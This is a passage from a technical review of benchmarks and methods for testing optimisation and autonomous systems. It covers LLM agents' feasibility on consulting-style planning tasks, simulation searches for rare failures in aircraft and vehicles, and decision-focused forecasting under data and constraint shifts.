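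Their benchmark can score repairs because each broken program has a known correct version. But a real conflict may not contain a mistake. If customers have ordered 110 units and the van holds 100, someone has to decide which customers wait. *OptiRepair* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds a second stage that checks whether a repaired supply-chain plan makes operational sense. Their two small trained models passed both stages in 81.7% of problems.

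### Work for paying clients

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 31 tasks from consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. The agents received the client's original files, with identifying details removed. They could write programs, use solvers and question a simulated client who supplied business facts but no technical advice. A delivery counted as feasible only if its plans passed hidden checks on every test case.

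Eleven models attempted each task five times in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running programming agents. xAI's Grok 4.6 had the highest feasibility rate at 88.4%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 77.4%, and Tencent's Hy3 had the lowest rate at 45.2%. The eleven do not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, so the results do not measure what the latest models can do.

Feasible deliveries averaged 97% to 101% of the expert's quality, depending on the model. Grok 4.6 reached 86.6% of the expert's level on the overall score, which counts infeasible deliveries as zero. Infeasible deliveries account for 11.6 of the missing 13.4 points, so feasibility is again the bigger problem, even with tools and real projects. The comparison favours the expert, however, because clients had already accepted the reference solutions, and it doesn't measure how often another expert would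 fail on the same tasks.

Agents used a general-purpose solver in 78.0% of tasks, compared with 93.5% for the expert. They more often used simple rules that build a plan one choice at a time, in 29.6% of tasks compared with the expert's 19.4%. Using a solver more often doesn't seem to be enough to ensure feasible plans. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max both used one in 87.1% of tasks, but their feasibility rates were 65.2% and 78.7%.

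Many failures began before the solver ran. Reviewers found that 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors concerned fixed constraints, while 69.0% of Grok 4.6's concerned the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. Agents asked at least 86.7% of their questions before writing any solver code and seldom went back to the client when a result looked wrong.

The software around the model also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, GPT-5.6 Sol's feasibility rate rose from 84.5% to 92.9%, above Grok 4.6's rate in Claude Code, while GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 62.6% to 36.8%. Operators therefore need testbed results to identify the software as well as the model.

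### What to score

All-or-nothing feasibility should remain the main score, because partial credit can give an impossible plan a respectable score. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) scores power-grid plans by the share of constraints they satisfy. The power-flow equations make up about 40% of the constraints, and the models mostly failed them. A plan that broke all of these equations could still score about 60%, although no real grid could follow it.

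Small error rates on single constraints add up. The average number of constraints in a *SCHEDBench* problem ranges from about 30 to 740, depending on the problem family. If a model satisfies each constraint 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, about 97% of its plans will be feasible with 30 constraints, but only 48% with 740. Results should therefore include the number of constraints.

All-or-nothing scoring also ignores severity. A RoadForge plan that goes $500 over budget fails, and so does one that leaves a dealership without parts. Counting violations doesn't separate them, since each plan has one. A better measure would be the extra cost of the cheapest change that makes the plan feasible, which a solver can often compute. For constraints that must never be broken, such as a safety limit, the testbed should report the size of the violation in the constraint's own units.

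Missing answers should be counted separately from infeasible plans, because an operator can switch to a fallback when a plan is missing but may carry out an infeasible one without noticing. *ConstraintBench* counts attempts with no usable answer as infeasible, including 13 of Claude Opus 4.6's 200. Across the six models, most such errors occurred because the model used up its output budget before answering.

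Developers should also report results with and without a solver, and with and without an independent checker that lets the model try again. Tso and colleagues don't recommend direct answers for most practical work, but they show what happens when no solver is available or there is no time to run one. Retries help if failures are random, since a model that fails 35% of the time, independently on each attempt, would fail three times in a row only about 4% of the time. Retries help much less if the model misreads the problem in the same way each time, as may have happened in crew assignment, where GPT-5.2-pro failed all 20 tasks.

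## Simulation studies that search for rare failures

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still fail if a sensor misreads a distance or another driver turns unexpectedly. Testers can look for such failures in a simulator, but a good system almost never fails in ordinary random runs. Several research groups have therefore trained algorithms to steer simulations towards failure.

A search for rare failures can produce a single failure, a varied sample of failures, or an estimate of how often the system fails. Engineers can start debugging with one failure. They need a varied sample to judge whether they have found all the main kinds of failure, and an estimate of how often the system fails to decide whether it is safe enough to release. A method can do well at one of these and badly at the others.

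### Learning a likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) puts a learning algorithm in control of the disturbances, which are the random parts of a simulation, such as sensor errors, wind or other people's driving. Each run goes as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a chosen situation.
2. At every time step, the algorithm picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, so unlikely disturbances score worse.
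3. If the run ends safely, the algorithm pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system avoided failure. If the run ends in failure, it pays no penalty.
4. The algorithm adjusts its choices to increase the total reward, and the next run begins.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best-scoring failure is also the most likely one. Suppose one run ends in a collision after three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each. Its reward is ln(0.1³), or −6.9. A second run collides after two ordinary disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.4. A third run has three ordinary disturbances and misses the other vehicle by 50 metres. It scores about −50.3, assuming it loses one point for each metre. The first run scores highest.

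Ritchie Lee and four co-authors published the adaptive stress testing method in 2015. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

The researchers received the software as a compiled program and could not read its internal state. The search algorithm therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that using seeds also avoided having to control the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models one by one.

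Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near mid-air collision (an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18. They chose starting situations that were likely to lead to a collision and then steered the search towards one, so the 18% is not a collision probability. In the other 82 situations, they could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

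A search with three aircraft found collisions in 25 of 100 situations. In some of the collisions, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the software instructed all three to hold the same climb rate, so none gained height over the others. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. One reproducible example is enough to repair a fault of this kind, however rare it is.

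### Learning the distribution of failures

AST tends to settle on one kind of failure, because a small variation on a good path is usually the easiest way to keep the reward high. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) is designed to find many kinds. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to produce whole sequences of disturbances:

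1. Draw random sequences from the nominal distribution, simulate each one, and record how close the system came to failing.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the worst 30%, came at least that close.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate a sequence for any requested distance from failure.
4. Request distances between the threshold and zero, simulate the new sequences, and store the results.
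5. Tighten the threshold using the new runs, retrain on the stored sequences that meet it, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

If the lorry's closest approach in random runs is usually 20 metres, for example, the model might first learn to produce approaches of 15 metres, then 8, then collisions. Each round gives it examples slightly worse than those it could produce before. The aim is to sample failures in proportion to how often they would occur.

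### Failure rate, density and coverage

Delecki and colleagues use three scores to compare the generated failures with true ones from a long series of plain random runs. The failure rate is the share of generated disturbances that make the system fail. Density measures how closely the generated runs cluster where true failures are common. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated run nearby.

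A generated run is "nearby" a true failure if it falls within that failure's neighbourhood, which extends to its fifth-nearest true failure. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated run. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated run falls into, divided by five, and can exceed 1.

The scores can differ widely for the same sampler. The shop's ordering software fails when demand is above 174.4 or below 25.6 units. Suppose a long random test produced ten failures, at demands of 175, 176, 178, 181 and 190, and of 25, 24, 22, 19 and 10. For simplicity, let each failure's neighbourhood extend only to the nearest other failure. A sampler that always proposes a demand of 179 has a failure rate of 100%. Its density is 2 because 179 falls into the neighbourhoods of 178 and 181. Its coverage is only 20% because it reaches two of the ten neighbourhoods,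 and it never finds the failures at low demand.

The same thing happened in two of Delecki and colleagues' simulations. In one, a small spacecraft had to land on a pad despite errors in its readings of position and tilt. In the other, an automatic system had to pull an F-16 fighter out of a dive before it hit the ground. Each method could run up to 100,000 simulations. The cross-entropy method, an older approach, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure.

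| Test | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 66.7% | 0.653 | 0.876 |
| Lander | AST | 91.2% | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
| F-16 | DiFS | 68.7% | 0.886 | 0.981 |
| F-16 | AST | 41.0% | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42.4% | 0.742 | 0.341 |

On the lander, AST had the highest failure rate but covered only about 3% of the true failures. A testbed that ranked methods by failure rate would put AST first.

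In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (June 2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues used the same scores for a simulated car crossing a four-way junction. They added errors to the simulated car's readings of another car's position and speed. DiFS assumes a fixed starting situation, but their version can generate failures for any starting positions and speeds. They trained a separate model for each direction the other car could come from.

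When the other car came from the south, about 1.45 in a million random runs ended in a collision. The diffusion model had a failure rate of 21.3%, a density of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.80, while the cross-entropy method found no failures. When the other car came from the north, the cross-entropy method had a higher failure rate than the diffusion model (1.30% vs. 0.48%) but lower coverage (0.48 vs. 0.90). The diffusion model's coverage was only 0.43 when the other car came from the west.

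Measuring density and coverage takes a lot of computation because it requires true failures for comparison. To collect about a thousand on the lander, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion random simulations, which would take 520 days on one processor core. Wang and colleagues needed 707 million for the southern approach alone. Testers can therefore measure density and coverage only where plain random testing is feasible, and have to hope that methods that do well there also do well on more reliable systems.

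### A commercial lorry

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried AST and DiFS in July on a more reliable system, the software of a commercial self-driving lorry, running in a simulator. Three of the nine authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops such lorries and supported the work.

In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts into the lane in front of the lorry. At every time step, the search adds an error to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the lengthwise error is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, so it is 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres ahead. The sideways error is much smaller.

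| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random testing | none | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | about 3% |

Warner and colleagues write that both searches found failures in just 300 runs, but this count leaves out training and the tuning of AST, which took 4,500 runs (15 settings with 300 runs each). The tuning mattered, since with some learning rates only 3% of the training runs ended in a collision. The comparison with random sampling still favours the searches. DiFS produced collisions during 1,000 training runs, half of which were plain random runs, while 2,000 random runs produced none.

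According to Warner and colleagues, almost all earlier demonstrations of such methods in driving used simpler academic planners. One of these, the Intelligent Driver Model, collided in 40.1% of plain random runs in their comparison. At that rate, ten random runs produce about four collisions, so a search adds little. A search also uses information from near misses, and a reliable planner produces few of them. Success on an academic planner is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a product. The lorry study reduces this doubt, although it covers only one type of manoeuvre and one planner.

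The study doesn't provide a failure probability, but the absence of collisions in 2,000 random runs implies one below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, for this scenario and the assumed errors. The 94.6% and 3% describe how well the algorithms steer the search towards failures, not how often the lorry would crash.

It also does not measure coverage, because there were no true failures to compare with. Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures than AST. This is plausible given the earlier results, but nine collisions in the evaluation runs are not many to judge by. DiFS's failures were also much more likely under the assumed errors. The average log-probability of a run was −1,491 for DiFS and −2,870 for AST, and each drop of 2.3 makes a run ten times less likely. Part of this difference may come from the length of the runs, since the log-probability is summed only over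 the steps before the collision.

Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in 300 collisions from AST. This method finds a few basic patterns over time that can be added together in different amounts to approximate every sequence of errors. They then used an algorithm to group similar patterns, found three main groups, and converted each back into a typical sequence of errors. When they replayed these sequences, the lorry collided in every scenario they tried.

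Engineers can use such a sequence as a regression test, rerunning it after every software change. The grouping also showed that errors in the distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors. But all 300 collisions came from AST, which tends to find similar failures, so the three groups may not be the three main ways in which the lorry fails. The first three patterns also explained only 40% of the variation in the lengthwise errors. Some of the structure came from the search itself, since AST shifted the perceived position to the right before the collision even though this shift did not contribute to it.

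### Stopping at the first failure

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, July 2026) uses a diffusion model to find a single failure with few simulations. The method first trains the model on random inputs and the system's responses, then trains a second network to score how close a run comes to failure. DiffTilt generates many candidate inputs, steers them towards high scores, simulates only one, and uses the result to improve the scoring network. It stops as soon as a simulation violates the specification.

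The steering multiplies the probability of each run by e^(βS), where S is the run's score and β sets the strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose 1% of runs fail and score 1, while the rest score 0. With β = 5, each failure becomes about 148 times as likely relative to a safe run, and failures make up 60% of the sample. With β = 10, they make up over 99.5%.

Khandait and colleagues prove that this raises the share of failures whenever failing runs tend to score higher than safe ones. The guarantee applies to the learned model of the system, and a larger β can magnify that model's errors. DiffTilt therefore checks each selected input in the real simulator before reporting a failure.

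Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, which fits a linear approximation of the system and searches the approximation for failures. In one task, five simulated cars in a line had to keep more than 7.5 units apart. After training on 4,000 examples, DiffTilt found a violation in all ten attempts and needed 10 to 18 simulations on average, depending on the size of its first batch. FReaK needed an average of 110.5. But the training examples also come from simulations, so DiffTilt would use fewer simulations in total only after about 40 such searches. Khandait and colleagues reuse the same trained model for every specification of a system, so the training simulations have to be run only once per system.

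DiffTilt never found a violation of three of the specifications for an automatic gearbox, although FReaK found violations of each in every attempt, with fewer than nine simulations on average. Two of the three concerned how long a gear stays engaged. A small change to the throttle usually leaves the gear unchanged, so the score could not guide the search. A tester who used only DiffTilt might have concluded that the gearbox met all three specifications.

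On another task with the five cars, DiffTilt succeeded in two or three of ten attempts and FReaK in all ten. Khandait and colleagues note that DiffTilt needed far fewer simulations when it succeeded, 15 to 25 compared with 177. But they stopped DiffTilt after at most 46 simulations, so it had no chance to succeed more slowly. A fair comparison would give both methods the same limit and include the attempts that reach it without succeeding.

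The best results came from tasks in which a tractor and trailer had to reach a target position. The specification was that the vehicle never reaches the target, so reaching it counted as a "failure". DiffTilt succeeded in all ten attempts in each of six settings, while FReaK succeeded in all ten only in the two parking tasks. This is evidence that DiffTilt can find rare outcomes, but reaching a target is a planning problem rather than the discovery of a fault.

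### From a sample of failures to a probability

Good coverage doesn't ensure a good estimate of the failure probability. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (January 2025) tested both in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. They trained a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns simulation outcomes into points from a standard normal distribution. In this latent space, outcomes that formed awkward curved shapes become a round cloud, which is easier to search. The algorithm searches this space for failures, converts the points back into outcomes, and weights them by importance sampling to estimate the failure probability.

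The table gives their average results with the cross-entropy method. The errors are relative to the probability from plain random runs, so −50% means the estimate was half that probability.

| Simulated system | Failure probability | Space searched | Error in estimate | Coverage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 0.72% | Latent | +48% | 0.791 | 4,560 |
| Mobile robot | 0.72% | Original | −54% | 0.378 | 11,040 |
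| Racing car | 0.62% | Latent | −4% | 0.813 | 29,900 |
| Racing car | 0.62% | Original | −1% | 0.555 | 34,200 |
| F-16 | 0.43% | Latent | −61.5% | 0.586 | 300,000 |
| F-16 | 0.43% | Original | −100% | 0.023 | 895,000 |

Searching the latent space improved coverage in all three systems and took fewer samples. On the racing car, it also gave much more consistent estimates, with a standard deviation between trials of about one percentage point, compared with 66 in the original space. Searching the original space gave a smaller average error for the car, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

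On the F-16, the latent search raised coverage from 0.023 to 0.586, but its estimate was about 0.17% instead of 0.43%. The 20 trials agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point, so repeating the search would not have revealed the error. On the robot, another algorithm that searched the original space had a coverage of only 0.565, but its average error was 6%, compared with 48% for the latent search.

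One possible cause is how Kruse and colleagues define failure during the search. They draw the smallest ellipsoid around a set of known failures and count every point inside it as a failure. The ellipsoid can include safe outcomes, which raises the estimate, or leave out failures unlike the known ones, which lowers it. The flow's probabilities for some outcomes may also be wrong.

These failures are not very rare, so plain testing would have estimated their probability well. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million simulations. Counting the failures in that many random runs would estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 1.5%.

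The aircraft study shows how to separate a search for failures from a probability estimate. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which one collision-avoidance system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations for each system, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. They did not estimate the reduction in risk from these counts, but cited plain simulations, including a set of 75 million encounters in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 17% lower with ACAS X.

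### Which simulated failures count

A simulated failure is useful only if the scenario is physically possible and likely enough to matter. A search with no limits on the scenarios it creates can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so it reveals no fault in the system.

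The starting situation must also be possible. In one of Lee and colleagues' encounters, two aircraft started out flying apart but turning towards each other, and ACAS X failed to prevent a near collision. The researchers could not say how the aircraft would have got into those positions. The search kept every later disturbance within its probability model, but that does not make a failure realistic if the aircraft could never have reached their starting situation.

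Estimating how likely a failure is requires a realistic model of the disturbances. Wang and colleagues chose their sensor errors to produce a reasonable failure rate rather than to match a real sensor. The printed variance of 1/0.15 gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 units, while a lane in the simulation is 0.04 units wide. Unless the errors use another unit or the figure is a misprint, the car had almost no usable sensor information, and its collision probabilities are of little use for estimating risk at real junctions.

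Warner and colleagues instead treat their error model as an upper limit, and argue that a real sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This may be wrong if the real errors persist from one time step to the next, as they do when a sensor is badly mounted and always reads too far left. Their model treats the error at each time step as independent of the others.

With 200 independent sensor errors, the chance that their average is at least half a standard deviation too high is less than one in a trillion. If the sensor instead has one constant error drawn from the same distribution, the chance is about 31%. Delecki and colleagues found that the lander failed mainly because of nearly constant offsets in its readings. A model with independent errors would give these failures a probability near zero, but a poorly calibrated sensor could cause them every day. The lorry's record of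 2,000 random runs without a collision depends on the error model in the same way. Warner and colleagues also did not test whether the lorry's simulated failures recur on a track or road.

Scenarios are easier to keep physically possible in these driving studies than in a supply chain. The search changes only the sensor readings, and the simulator calculates how the vehicles move, so no vehicle can jump across the road. A stress test for a warehouse may have to generate the stock records themselves. Suppose it produces a day with an opening stock of 40, deliveries of 80 and sales of 130, which leaves a closing stock of −10. The ordering software might crash, and the test would then report a failure on a day that cannot happen.

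Even a modest violation rate can produce far more false failures than real ones. Suppose a scenario generator has a violation rate of 9.1%, the same as plain flow matching in the ball experiment, and the software fails on every impossible scenario and on one in a thousand possible ones. Out of 100,000 scenarios, the 9,100 impossible ones cause 9,100 failures, while the 90,900 possible ones cause about 91, so 99% of the reported failures are false. A search makes this worse because it rewards scenarios that cause failures, which steers it towards impossible ones.

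Stress tests therefore need generators that preserve constraints during the search. Repairing a scenario afterwards can turn a failing scenario into a harmless one. For example, if a repair cuts sales from 130 to 120 to match the available stock, the software may run normally. The tester then has to simulate the repaired scenario again and feed the result back into the search. DiffTilt's tractor-trailer test comes close to preserving constraints in this way, because projection keeps every trajectory within the limits on steering, speed and collisions during the search.

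## Experiments on decisions made after the data have shifted

Testers searching for rare failures choose the distribution from which they draw disturbances. Conditions in use can drift away from that distribution, and a system may keep making decisions that suited earlier data even if it never violates a constraint.

### What regret measures

For a decision z with cost C(z, x) under conditions x, the extra cost over the best decision is

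regret(z) = E[C(z, x)] − min over z′ of E[C(z′, x)], with x drawn from Q

where Q is the distribution after the shift and z′ can be any feasible decision.

Suppose the shop's mean demand rises from 100 to 130, the standard deviation stays at 20, and the shop keeps ordering 125.6 units. It now runs short by 10.353 units a day on average and has 5.984 left over, so it pays 5.984 + 9 × 10.353, or about 99.2 a day. The best order is now 155.6, at a cost of 35.1 a day, the same as the best order's cost before the shift because the spread of demand hasn't changed. The regret is therefore 99.2 − 35.1, or about 64.1 a day.

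At a Wasserstein distance of 30, the worst-case bound is 305.1 a day, about three times this cost. The distribution behind the bound adds 300 units of demand on the busiest tenth of days, but the old order has no regret under it. Demand still exceeds 125.6 on 10% of days, so ordering one more unit would cost 1 on nine days out of ten and save 9 on the tenth, for no net gain. The shop therefore has no reason to order more under the worst case for cost.

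Forecast error is a poor substitute for regret because errors of the same size can have very different costs. The shop's old forecast of 100 is 30 units too low. A forecast of 160 would be 30 units too high and would lead to an order of 185.6, which costs about 55.8 a day. Its regret would be 20.7, a third of the regret from the low forecast, although the squared errors are the same.

Large prediction errors do not always lead to worse decisions. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. If a forecaster predicts 50 minutes for the slowest route, an error of 20 minutes, the driver still takes the fastest. If it predicts 13 minutes for the fastest, an error of only 3 minutes, the driver takes the 12-minute route and loses 2 minutes.

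Mandi and colleagues compute regret case by case, against the best decision for the exact costs that occurred, which gives higher figures than the formula above. A shop that knew each day's demand in advance would order exactly that amount and incur no cost. By this measure, the order of 125.6 had a regret of 35.1 a day even before the shift, when no fixed order could have done better. Testbed organisers have to say which comparison they use, because only the case-by-case one counts unavoidable uncertainty as regret.

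### Five ways for conditions to differ

In their tutorial on generative models for decision-making, Cheng and colleagues list five reasons why the distribution that matters for a decision can differ from the one in past data.

| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regime shift | The system operates in a new region, season or market | The shop's mean demand rises from 100 to 130 |
| Stress shift | Planners want conditions that are worse than usual but plausible | A utility plans repair crews for a severe storm |
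| Contextual shift | The uncertainty depends on something the operator can observe | A forecast of cold weather raises tomorrow's expected power demand |
| Partial observation | A noisy measurement reveals part of a hidden state | A sensor suggests that a power line is nearer its limit than planners thought |
| Equilibrium shift | The choices of many agents together produce the conditions | Drivers all head for the same fast road and congest it |

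With the weather forecast and the line sensor, the operator has learned something and the world may not have changed, so the remedy is to use the information. The congested road is harder to test, because past data can't show how drivers will respond to a new routing system. (The next section covers shifts that a system's own actions cause.)

Cheng and colleagues tested decisions under a stress shift by choosing portfolios of six exchange-traded funds. They trained a flow-based generator on daily returns up to the end of 2024 and optimised one portfolio for its ordinary scenarios. They optimised four others for adverse versions of those scenarios, with different penalties on how far the adversary moved each return. They then compared the portfolios on 2025 returns, first unchanged and then with 0.1 percentage points subtracted from each fund's daily return.

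One of the milder adversaries gave the best results in both tests. However, the researchers identified it from those same results, so the comparison doesn't show that an investor could have picked it in advance. The stress test also can't distinguish between the portfolios. Each portfolio's weights add up to one, so subtracting 0.1 points from every fund subtracts 0.1 points from every portfolio and leaves the regret of each unchanged. A shift tests decisions only if it affects some options more than others, for example by lowering share prices but not bond prices.

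Cheng and colleagues' other example, a generator of power-outage scenarios for ten counties around Atlanta, doesn't include a decision. They trained the generator on 245,472 snapshots taken 15 minutes apart and checked that its scenarios matched the real outage counts and the correlations between counties. A utility would also want to know whether crews placed according to these scenarios would restore power sooner. The generator treats the snapshots as independent, so it can show how widely a storm cuts power but not for how long.

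### Training a forecaster on its decisions

In many operations, a model forecasts costs or demand and a solver turns the forecast into a decision. The usual training method minimises the squared error of the forecast. Decision-focused learning instead minimises the regret of the resulting decision, which prioritises reducing the forecast errors that lead to worse decisions.

Regret is awkward to minimise directly. In the example with three routes, suppose the forecaster predicts 13 minutes for the 10-minute route and 12 for the 12-minute route. Lowering the first prediction to 12.9 doesn't change the driver's choice, so the regret stays at 2 minutes and gives the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust the prediction.

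A popular remedy, SPO+, replaces regret with a quantity that is never smaller than regret and changes gradually with the predictions. For the two faster routes, it equals twice the predicted time of the 10-minute route minus twice that of the 12-minute route, plus 2, or zero if the result is negative. It is 4 when the predictions are 13 and 12 minutes, and 1 when they are 11.5 and 12, even though the driver then chooses the right route. It reaches zero at 11 and 12, when the right route is predicted to be a minute faster.

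*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) derives the training direction directly for problems with a smooth, curved cost. Its method, PEAR, removes the part of the forecast error that can't affect the decision under the constraints that currently bind. For example, if an investor must put all the money into two shares, only the difference between the two forecasts matters. If the forecasts are too high by 3 points and 1 point, the average error of 2 points doesn't affect the decision, so PEAR trains only on the remaining errors of +1 and −1, rescaled for the curvature of the cost. For linear problems such as routing, it adds a small artificial curvature and puts back a little of the removed error.

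This derivation also shows how decision-focused training can go wrong when the constraints change, because it doesn't penalize errors that are harmless under the original constraints. If the investor can now also keep some money in cash, forecasts that are 2 points too high for both shares lead to buying too many of them.

### When the constraints change

Lee and colleagues trained forecasters under one set of constraints and evaluated them under another, leaving the process that generated the costs unchanged. In the route problem, the forecaster predicts the cost of each of 40 one-way streets on a five-by-five grid of junctions, and a solver finds the cheapest path from one corner to the opposite one. For the test, the path had to connect the other two corners, and some streets were reversed.

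In the knapsack problem, the forecaster predicts the values of 100 items, and a solver packs the most valuable selection within a weight limit. The limit was 50% of the items' total weight during training, and the researchers then changed it to 30%, 70% or 90%.

The table shows regret as a percentage of the best possible total, averaged over five training runs. The results are for the version of each problem in which costs or values depend on the inputs in the most complicated way. All methods except squared error are decision-focused. PFYL and DBB perturb the forecasts to see how the decision changes, and LAVA compares the best solution with its neighbours.

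| Training | Route, unchanged | Route, new corners | Knapsack, 50% | Knapsack, 30% | Knapsack, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| SPO+ | 4.4% | 43.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| PFYL | 5.2% | 32.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| DBB | 14.8% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| LAVA | 6.2% | 123.4% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| PEAR | 4.2% | 21.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

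On the route problem, the change of corners reversed the ranking. Before the change, SPO+ had less than a third of the regret of squared-error training. Afterwards it had about three times as much, and LAVA had far more than SPO+. Squared-error training then had the lowest regret, but at 14% this was still high. The effect is clearer when costs are simple enough for the forecaster to learn well. Squared-error training then had a regret of 0.14% both before and after the change, while the regret of SPO+ rose from 0.12% to 9.4%.

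Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused methods memorised good paths instead of learning each street's cost. The grid's geometry offers a more specific explanation. Suppose a forecaster overestimates the cost of both streets into a junction by 5 and underestimates the cost of both streets out of it by 5. Every path through the junction uses one of each, so the errors cancel and don't affect regret. Once the north–south streets run the other way, a path can use both overestimated streets, for an error of +10, or both underestimated ones, for −10. Squared-error training would have corrected each street's estimate separately.

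The knapsack results are more favourable to decision-focused learning. With the tighter limit of 30%, four of the five methods had lower regret than squared-error training, and PEAR had less than half as much. At 90%, only PEAR beat squared-error training. This may be because, when nearly all the items fit, the choice depends on ranking the least valuable ones correctly, which hardly matters when half the items fit.

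A third test trained forecasters for portfolios that could only buy shares, then allowed the portfolios to bet against shares as well. Squared-error training again had the lowest regret after the change, at 120% for the smallest permitted bets, compared with 124% for PEAR and 129–130% for two other decision-focused methods. Before the change, all four methods had regrets between 85% and 91%. None of these forecasters came close to the best decision because share returns are so hard to predict, which makes this test weaker evidence about the training methods than the other two.

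### When the workload changes

*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, February 2026) studies a shift in the data with the constraints held fixed. The task is to reserve computing capacity for a service that runs language models. A forecaster predicts the workload in each of 28 time slots. Reserving too little capacity lowers the quality of the service, while reserving too much wastes power, because idle capacity still uses about a third as much power as busy capacity.

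Their method trains the forecaster against a diffusion model that generates difficult workloads:

1. The diffusion model learns the real workloads from the training data.
2. It then shifts towards workloads on which the current forecaster leads to bad decisions. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the real data.
3. The forecaster trains on these workloads, again to improve the decisions, and the cycle repeats.

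The researchers trained all the forecasters on records of conversations with language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023 and tested them on seven datasets, including conversations from 2024, requests for code from both years, and mixtures. Regret is the share of the best possible net benefit that the decisions failed to achieve.

| Training | Average regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
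| 3D-Learning | 0.164 | 0.314 |
| Robust training with Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.261 | 0.507 |
| Extra data with random gaps | 0.277 | 0.522 |
| Extra data with random noise | 0.292 | 0.564 |
| Robust training with Wasserstein distance | 0.335 | 0.689 |
| Plain decision-focused learning | 0.363 | 0.683 |

Plain decision-focused learning had the highest average regret. The table doesn't include plain squared-error training, so it can't show whether decision-focused training was the cause. Wen and colleagues did compare the two objectives within 3D-Learning, training both versions on difficult workloads from a diffusion model. Decision-focused training was 6.1% better on average but slightly worse on three of the seven datasets, one of which had almost no shift. 3D-Learning as a whole reduced average regret by 55% relative to plain decision-focused learning, so in this task the choice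 of training data mattered much more than the choice between regret and squared error.

These results are consistent with the route experiment. When the workload changes, the forecast still serves the same purpose, so errors that were harmless in training mostly remain harmless. A change in constraints can make those errors harmful. Both changes can occur in a supply chain, for instance when demand rises and a port closes, so a testbed should change the data and the constraints separately before changing them together.

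The distance between the training and test data predicted regret poorly. The 2024 conversations were much further from the training data than the held-out 2023 conversations (a Wasserstein distance of 0.0961 compared with 0.0001), yet 3D-Learning's regret was lower on them (0.028 compared with 0.052). Its regret was 0.278 on the 2024 code requests, which were almost the same distance from the training data (0.1011) as the 2024 conversations.

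All six methods had their highest regret on a dataset that combines code requests from 2023 and 2024. 3D-Learning's regret was 0.221 on the 2023 requests and 0.278 on the 2024 requests, so its regret on a random mixture should fall between the two, but the reported figure for the combined dataset is 0.314. The mixture may contain an unusual selection of requests. Testbed organisers should publish how they build such mixtures, since the worst-case figure can depend on it.

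### Reducing the largest regrets

A forecaster with a low average regret may still cause a few very bad decisions. In November, Mandi and colleagues presented a method that minimises the CVaR of regret, for example the average over the 10% of training cases with the highest regret. In each small batch of cases, it does the following:

1. It computes a loss for each case, such as SPO+.
2. It finds the threshold that 90% of the losses stay below.
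3. It gives each case a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−β(loss/threshold − 1))), where β sets how sharply the weights rise around the threshold.
4. It adjusts the forecaster, with each case counting in proportion to its weight.

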